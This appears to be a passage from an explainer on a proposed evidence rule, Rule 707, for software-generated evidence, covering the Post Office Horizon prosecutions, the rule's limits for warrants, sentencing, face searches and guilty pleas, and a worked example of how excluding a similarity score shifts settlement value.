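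That presumption helped the Post Office use records from its faulty Horizon accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Defendants had little chance of proving a fault in a system they couldn't inspect. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how criminal courts should test evidence produced by software.

Rule 707 would put the burden on the party offering the evidence, which is fairer to defendants like those in the Horizon cases. It would also require more than proof that the computer worked. The museum's software worked properly, so the painter could have met the old English test and still had no good evidence of copying.

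### Decisions made before trial

Rules about admissibility mainly protect people whose cases reach a trial. The federal evidence rules generally don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or sentences an offender. So Rule 707 wouldn't govern a warrant like the one for Alain Vizcay Osorio, or COMPAS scores in a report like the one on Loomis. It also wouldn't bind state courts, which decided *Loomis*, *Puloka* and *Matter of Weber*, though many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

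Police can also use an output that prosecutors never offer as evidence. After a face search leads to a suspect, the jury may hear only from the witness who picked that person from a line-up. The notice requirement in Rule 707 covers evidence that a party intends to offer, so it would not require prosecutors to tell the defence about the search.

Most cases end without a trial. Well over 90% of federal convictions follow a guilty plea, and only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. A defendant who spends months in jail, as Angela Lipps did, may accept a plea deal before any judge considers what the software's output proves.

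Evidence rules still affect settlements, because lawyers negotiate based on the evidence they expect a jury to see. Suppose the painter would receive $200,000 if she won, and both sides put her chances at 50% with the similarity score and 25% without it. Excluding the score would reduce her expected award from $100,000 to $50,000. But if the company's lawyers can't predict whether a judge would exclude the score, they may pay more to settle even when the judge would have excluded it.
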